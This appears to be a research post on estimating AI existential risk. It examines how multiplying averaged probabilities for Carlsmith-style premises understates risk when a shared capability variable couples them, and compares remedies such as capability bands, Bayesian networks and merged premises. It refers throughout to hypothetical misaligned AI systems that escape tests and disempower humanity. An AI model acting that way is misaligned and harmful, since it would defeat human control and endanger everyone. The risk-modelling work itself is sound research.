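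Another reader imagined a game in which the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. A win pays \$80 and a loss costs \$20. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the game is worth \$5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would turn down a good bet. By the same argument, the figure to use for AI catastrophe is the ordinary average, 9.7%. Froolow replied that both averages are only summaries and that the spread of the results matters more than either.

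But the 9.7% has a problem as well, and it is the same one that comes up when someone multiplies threshold-only probabilities. Let $X_1, \dots, X_6$ be the six answers in one run. The spreadsheet draws them independently, so

$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_6] = E[X_1] \times E[X_2] \times \cdots \times E[X_6]$$

As the number of runs grows, the ordinary average converges on the product of the six average answers, so the sampling adds nothing to it. One reader pointed this out and asked Froolow to check, and multiplying the averages directly gave 9.74%. The small difference from the simulated result is probably due to respondents who skipped questions. The sampling also removes any connection between the answers, whether it comes from capability, general pessimism or anything else.

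Froolow measured the effect of coupling after a reader asked about it. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the results gives 17.3%, almost twice the average from the random draws. The geometric mean rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow didn't think an error of about that size would invalidate the analysis, because the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

A critic's example with two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, illustrates how independent sampling affects the typical run as well as the mean. Aida gives each of six premises 10%, for a total probability of one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, for a total of 94%.

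| | Keep each forecaster's answers together | Draw each answer separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Share of totals below 3% | 50% | 89% |
| Typical total | Either almost 0% or 94% | 0.1% |

Nobody in this example believes that the risk is 0.1%. A typical random run takes three answers from Aida and three from Bjorn, and Aida's three are enough to make the product tiny. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends partly on mixing different people's answers in this way. It isn't clear how much of the real survey's skew comes from mixing, because many respondents did give at least one low figure.

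The right column depends on why Aida and Bjorn disagree. If their answers to different premises reflect separate judgments that could be wrong independently, it makes sense to mix their answers. If they disagree about one underlying matter, such as how capable AI will become, then either Aida or Bjorn is roughly right about most of the premises. One reader asked whether the correlation comes from errors of reasoning, which we might want to remove by mixing, or from the structure of the situation, which we should keep.

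Another reason to keep each person's answers together is that a respondent's probability of disempowerment is conditional on the earlier steps, and how much it should rise depends on what that respondent thinks those steps imply. Multiplying one respondent's probability of misalignment by another's probability of disempowerment gives a number that follows from neither person's beliefs. Even with the answers kept together, the 17.3% could be too low if respondents didn't update enough on the earlier steps, or too high if people who are drawn to such surveys are unusually worried about AI.

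Froolow acknowledged this weakness, describing the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In a reply, Froolow mentioned people who suggest that if AI is more revolutionary than we expect, we will be keener to deploy it, readier to give it access to dangerous resources and less able to stop it. This is very close to the claim that capability is a common cause. Froolow answered that the survey showed more correlation than chance would produce, but mostly in the question about alignment. There were also still many low-risk runs after the most closely related steps were merged, reducing the six steps to four.

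The second point is a reasonable defence of the skew but a poor defence of the 9.7%, because merging two steps preserves only the link between those two. The spreadsheet still draws the remaining four independently. Carlsmith concedes in footnote 181 of his report that his own sampling had a similar fault.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few low answers. A reader suggested trimming the extremes, as some professional forecasting groups do. When Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. After this trimming, only the question about containing a misbehaving AI still had answers spread over an order of magnitude. That question corresponds to premise 5, where capability probably matters most. It was also the only question on which self-described experts differed much from the other respondents, averaging 76% compared with 57% for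 all respondents.

### A staged estimate of 2.6%

Max Harms and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagree about the blogger's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The dispute is about one person's estimates, so there is no correlation between respondents to examine, but we can still work out how much depends on whether he updated from one stage to the next. Bentham's Bulldog assigns 30% to his second stage, that ordinary training fails to align superintelligent agents, and 30% to his third, that more sophisticated methods fail too.

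Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and that ordinary training and the sophisticated methods each fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Before we see any results, each has a 30% chance of failing, which matches the blogger's figures. Once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that the sophisticated methods also fail rises from 30% to 70%. The five-stage total is then 6.0% instead of 2.6%. This change applies only if the blogger estimated his second 30% without taking the first failure into account, which he denies.

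Capability probably matters less to this disagreement than to Carlsmith's argument. The blogger's first stage already assumes superintelligent agents, a far higher threshold than APS, which excludes many of the futures in which misaligned systems are too weak to win. He then gives the systems an 80% chance of being able to disempower humanity. Raising that to 100% would increase his total only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

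The exception is his fourth stage, that humans don't shut the systems down after near misses. Near misses have to come from systems that are dangerous but still beatable, so the probability of this stage depends on how long AI stays at that level on the way to superintelligence. His 40% could be far too low if AI passes through that level in a few weeks, and too high if it takes a decade.

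## Ways to put the variation into the estimate

Anyone worried about coupling could follow Bentham's Bulldog and assume more capable systems from the start, which leaves less variation. Other remedies are to split the range above the threshold, to include capability explicitly in the calculation, and to change the questions so that forecasters are less likely to forget to update. The three-band example gives an idea of how much each remedy helps. In that example, the joint probability of premises 3 to 5 is 16.5%, but multiplying the averages gives 10.4%.

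### Raising the threshold

If the threshold rises far enough to exclude the low band, the middle band has 60% of the remaining weight and the high band 40%. The probabilities of misalignment, deployment and disempowerment then average 0.55, 0.80 and 0.60, and their product is 26.4%. The true joint probability above the new threshold is 30.5%, so the product is 13% too low, compared with 37% before.

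Premise 1 also has to change, because only half of the futures above Carlsmith's threshold are above the new one. With his figures for the other premises, the probability of existential catastrophe then comes to 6.5%, but the correct total is 8.1%. About 1.0 of the missing 1.6 percentage points comes from the coupling that remains between the middle and high bands. The other 0.6 comes from catastrophes in the low band, which make up about 8% of the total and are no longer covered by the calculation.

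In this example, raising the threshold again to leave only the high band removes the coupling entirely. But a third of the catastrophes happen in the two lower bands, and leaving them out lowers the total to 5.4%, hardly better than the original 5.1%. A higher threshold therefore reduces the error from coupling but increases the error from omitted catastrophes, which fits Carlsmith's doubt that an ideal threshold exists.

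Coupling can also vanish when capability varies a great deal, if at least two of the three later probabilities don't change with it. For example, if every system above some level could escape from any test and defeat any human defence, the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 would not change with capability above that level. The probability of premise 3 could still vary without causing an error.

Near certainty has almost the same effect, because a probability that averages 95% has little room to vary. If two premises average 95% each, multiplying the averages gives about 90%, and the joint probability can't exceed 95%. If they average 50% each, multiplying gives 25%, but the joint probability could be as high as 50%.

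The definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of the later premises level off once that threshold is reached. Someone who literally believes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks those premises are close to certain once superintelligence exists, and can ignore coupling above the threshold. Someone who thinks governments would keep the strongest systems securely locked up has a deployment probability that is still falling as capability increases.

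Other common causes also remain when capability is fixed at any level, however high. For example, the blogger's two alignment stages both concern superintelligent agents, but the difficulty of alignment can still make their outcomes correlated.

Replacing "APS" with a threshold that sounds higher, such as "AGI", could include systems that Carlsmith's definition excludes. A commenter on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents a software version of Carlsmith's argument, describes a workshop that compared APS with other milestones. By some definitions, an AI that matched humans at everything requiring less than a minute of thought would count as AGI, but it could still lack almost all the abilities that make APS systems dangerous.

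### Splitting the range into bands

A forecaster can include the low-band catastrophes by estimating the premises separately on each side of the higher threshold and adding the results. In the example, the low band contributes 0.50 × 0.025, or 1.25%, and the two upper bands together contribute 0.50 × 0.264, or 13.2%. The sum is 14.5%, which closes about two thirds of the gap between 10.4% and 16.5%.

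A cut below the high band does better. It gives 15.4% and recovers about four fifths of the gap, because it isolates the futures in which all three premises are most likely. So a forecaster who can make only one cut should put it where systems become able to overpower large human organisations, rather than in the middle of the range.

What a set of bands captures follows from a standard identity. If $B$ is the band that a future falls into, then

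$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_4, p_5) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[p_4 \mid B],\, E[p_5 \mid B]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(p_4, p_5 \mid B)\big]$$

Adding up the bands accounts for the first term, which comes from differences between the bands, but the second term, which comes from differences within them, remains as an error.

With $n$ bands, premises 3 to 5 require $3n$ probabilities and $n - 1$ weights, since the last weight follows from the others. That is 3 judgements without a split, 7 with two bands, 11 with three and 19 with five. If capability is normally distributed and the bands are equally likely, splitting it into two bands removes 64% of the variance and requires four more judgements. Going from three bands to five removes another 11% and requires eight more.

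Bands help only if the forecaster gives them different probabilities, which people who prefer middling numbers may be unwilling to do. In the example, someone who halved the differences between the bands would recover only a quarter of the gap.

It is also unclear which capability level should decide a future's band. Using the highest level reached by 2070 puts every future in exactly one band, but the trillion-dollar disaster may have happened decades earlier, when the systems were much weaker. Using the level at the time of the disaster avoids that problem but leaves futures without a disaster unassigned. A forecaster who uses the 2070 level also has to remember that some futures stay in a low band because premise 4 came true and the disaster led to a ban.

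The workshop participants wanted to split premise 4 by scenario as well. Aligned APS systems might already be helping with defence, warning shots might have led to a strong response, a misaligned system might improve too fast for any response, or progress might be slow but every system misaligned. The participants thought a forecaster would have to estimate the damage in each scenario and add up the results, which made premises 4 and 5 hard to answer. Two of these scenarios differ in the speed of progress and two in the defences available, so capability bands alone would not separate them.

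### Giving capability its own variable

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, with a table of conditional probabilities for each one. For Carlsmith's argument, arrows would run from capability to premises 3, 4 and 5, and from each premise to the later ones. The calculation is then

$$P(3,4,5) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(3 \mid c)\, P(4 \mid 3, c)\, P(5 \mid 3, 4, c)$$

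with everything conditional on premises 1 and 2. This is the sum over bands again, except that the later probabilities can also depend on the earlier premises directly, which leaves room for other common causes such as weak institutions.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. They point out that the number of parameter pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. If a shared variable such as capability explains most of the correlation, a modeller can describe how each parameter depends on it instead of estimating the correlation for every pair.

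The best-known software version of Carlsmith's argument, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, has no such variable. The project aimed to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate, according to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). In the Carlsmith model, users set the six probabilities with sliders and the program multiplies them. Users can also replace each number with a distribution fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. With those distributions, a reviewer's total has a 50% chance of being below 1% and a 10% chance of being above 15%.

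*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the covariance formula and acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero, but its model still treats the six inputs as independent. The distributions describe how much reviewers disagree about each premise, not how much AI systems might differ from one future to another, and high capability never raises several probabilities at once in the model. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's figures lowers the median total risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The article calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion, for much the same reason that readers objected to Froolow's 1.6%.

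Nuclear engineers ran into the same difficulty decades ago. Apostolakis and Kaplan showed in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981) that multiplying mean failure probabilities gives the wrong answer when several components share one uncertain parameter. Imagine two valves of the same type, and an accident that happens only if both fail. Engineers are 90% sure that valves of this type fail once in 1,000 uses, but there is a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 10. The mean failure probability is 1.09%, and squaring it gives 0.012%. But both valves have the same rate, whichever it is, so the correct figure is

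$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10\%$$

or more than eight times as much. The valves fail independently once the rate is known. The link between them comes entirely from the engineers' ignorance of the rate, and nuclear analysts call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, covers it in its guidance on uncertain parameters.

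In a simulation, the remedy is to draw the failure rate once per run and use it for both valves. For Carlsmith's argument, this means drawing one capability level per run and using the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 at that level. MTAIR's model and Froolow's spreadsheet instead draw separately for each premise.

The valve analogy has limits. The valves share exactly the same number, so the error is a variance and always makes the product too low. Carlsmith's premises depend on capability in different ways, so their covariance could be negative. Engineers can also test valves. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters, its form and its completeness. Drawing capability once per run addresses uncertainty about a parameter. It doesn't determine whether the deployment curve rises or falls, which is a question of form,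 or how to count catastrophes that the six premises leave out, which is a question of completeness.

Cybersecurity researchers have built models with a shared capability variable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, constructed nine Bayesian networks for attacks by human criminals and states using AI. The root of each network is the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI can complete. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step of the attack, given that task and success at the previous step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study's version of this question, which was how likely attackers would be to manage a given step if they had an AI of a given capability. A user can enter the score of a known system, or spread the probability over several scores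 when the system is unknown. The network then averages products across those scores, as in the three-band example.

This takes a lot of work. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, has ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and written reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. They also tried using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. Its probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

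Their capability scale also stops at the hardest task in the benchmark. All systems that can complete that task share the top level, whether they barely complete it or could do far more. That may be acceptable for misuse of near-term AI. But in Carlsmith's argument, the top level probably contains most of the risk, so a scale built from existing benchmarks would miss much of the coupling.

Adding other common causes makes the tables grow fast. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for deciding when a risk is too high, and Jackson and colleagues note that such networks can include defences alongside the attackers' abilities. Premise 5 needs both, so with three levels of capability, three of defence and two of alignment difficulty, its table would already need 18 probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so if a disaster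 leads to a ban that limits capability, the modeller needs separate variables for capability before and after the disaster.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating such work, estimates that each MTAIR model took 200 to 400 expert-hours. Adding a capability variable to a finished model should take far less time, but finding defensible numbers for it would still be hard.

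### Merging premises and restating capability

Forecasters can avoid some updates by answering fewer questions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests combining premises 1 and 2 into one estimate of when AGI will arrive, keeping the alignment premise, and combining premises 4 to 6 into the chance of a takeover given misaligned systems. Carlsmith's own three-premise version has the same structure. A merged question also suits scenarios that would not naturally involve a trillion dollars of damage along the way, such as the quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure raised in the workshop.

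In the three-band example, a forecaster who merges premises 4 and 5 and correctly averages their joint probability over the original weights gets 30.1%. Multiplying by 40% for misalignment gives 12.1%, which recovers only about a quarter of the gap. Merging accounts for the link between deployment and disempowerment, but the forecaster still has to remember that misalignment makes the high band more likely. Merging premise 3 as well would remove the risk of forgetting this, but would leave one large judgement that nobody can inspect.

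The opposite approach is to keep all the premises and re-estimate the capability distribution after each one. A forecaster gives weights to the bands, estimates premise 3, then gives new weights assuming premise 3 is true, and so on. In the example, doing this correctly would give 16.5%, the same as the chain-rule calculation.

One check on the restated weights is that a band's new weight can't exceed its old weight divided by the probability of the premise. If the high band starts at 20% and premise 3 has a probability of 40%, granting premise 3 can raise the high band to 50% at most, and only if misalignment is certain there. Leaving the weights unchanged implies that misalignment is equally likely in every band, so a forecaster who doesn't believe that has missed an update.

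Forecasters seem able to answer questions of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues (2024; results reproduced in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*) asked experts how their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 would change after certain earlier events. Their probability started at 17%, rose to 23.4% if there was a power-seeking warning shot by 2050, and fell to 10.5% if there wasn't. These experts apparently thought that what such an event would reveal about AI outweighed the benefit of being warned. We can't tell from the survey how much of that was about capability, but a question about capability could take the same form.

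Forecasters who restate their weights have to update them in their heads, and may move them by a token amount because they know they're expected to. Fixed bands avoid this weakness, because forecasters who give probabilities for each band can leave the updating to Bayes' rule.

### Estimating the chance of reaching safety

Eli Lifland, who gave a 30% probability to Carlsmith's six premises together, used his review to propose a larger change. He thinks forecasters should approach AI as players approach strategy board games, by considering which positions would put them in a strong place to win. They would estimate how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an APS system that disempowers humanity. An intermediate goal might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with weaker, aligned AI systems watching for dangerous ones.

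Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will succeed. They may then forget that new developers keep arriving, each of whom could cause a catastrophe. The reframing brings in time as well. If each year carries a probability $h$ of catastrophe and a probability $s$ of reaching safety, and one of them eventually happens, catastrophe comes first with probability

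$$\frac{h}{h+s}$$

With $h$ at 2% and $s$ at 8%, this is 20%. If more capable systems doubled the yearly risk $h$ and halved $s$, the yearly chance of reaching safety, it would be 50%. Capability therefore affects the estimate even though none of the questions mentions a threshold.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-optimal future would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could say more in his report about the need for a state in which no actor deploys such systems. Lifland accepted that other disasters were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe.

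The reframing doesn't remove coupling, and it can reverse the direction of the error. Safety might require three successes, such as solving alignment, building strong defences and agreeing on limits. If each has a 90% chance when progress is slow and a 50% chance when it is fast, and slow and fast progress are equally likely, each has a 70% chance on average. Multiplying these averages gives a 34% chance of safety, but the correct figure is 43% because slow progress helps with all three. Forecasters who multiply the averages would therefore overestimate the danger. Comparing their estimate with one from Carlsmith's premises is useful because ignoring the coupling pushes the two apart.

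### What the extra judgements buy

The table gives the probability of existential catastrophe in the three-band example under each remedy, using Carlsmith's figures for the remaining premises. Lifland's proposal is left out because it replaces the premises.

| Method | Extra judgements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the averages | – | 5.1% |
| Raise the threshold above the low band | None, but a new premise 1 | 6.5% |
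| Merge premises 4 and 5 | One fewer | 6.0% |
| One cut, below the middle band | 4 | 7.1% |
| One cut, below the high band | 4 | 7.6% |
| Restate three weights after each premise | 6 | 8.1% if done correctly |
| Three separate bands | 8 | 8.1% |

A single cut improves the estimate the most for the effort involved. It makes most of the correction with four extra numbers, and even a badly placed cut works better than raising the threshold. A full Bayesian network makes more sense for someone who also wants to represent institutions, defences and alignment difficulty, or to update the estimate as evidence comes in.

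Bounds take even less work. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* suggests computing best and worst cases when the correlations are unknown. If we know only that the three premises average 40%, 65% and 40%, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If we also assume that none of them becomes less likely as capability rises, their joint probability must be at least 10.4%, which puts the total between 5.1% and 19.8%. That range is wide, but we can compute it without estimates for the individual capability bands. A forecaster who would make the same decision at both ends of the range doesn't need a more precise estimate.

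Otherwise, the weight of the high band is the number most worth debating. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the low band to the high one raises the joint probability from 16.5% to 21.7%, nearly as large a change as the correction for coupling. Someone who multiplies averages faces the same uncertainty, since the shift also raises their product from 10.4% to 14.3%, but they never have to state how likely they think very capable systems are.
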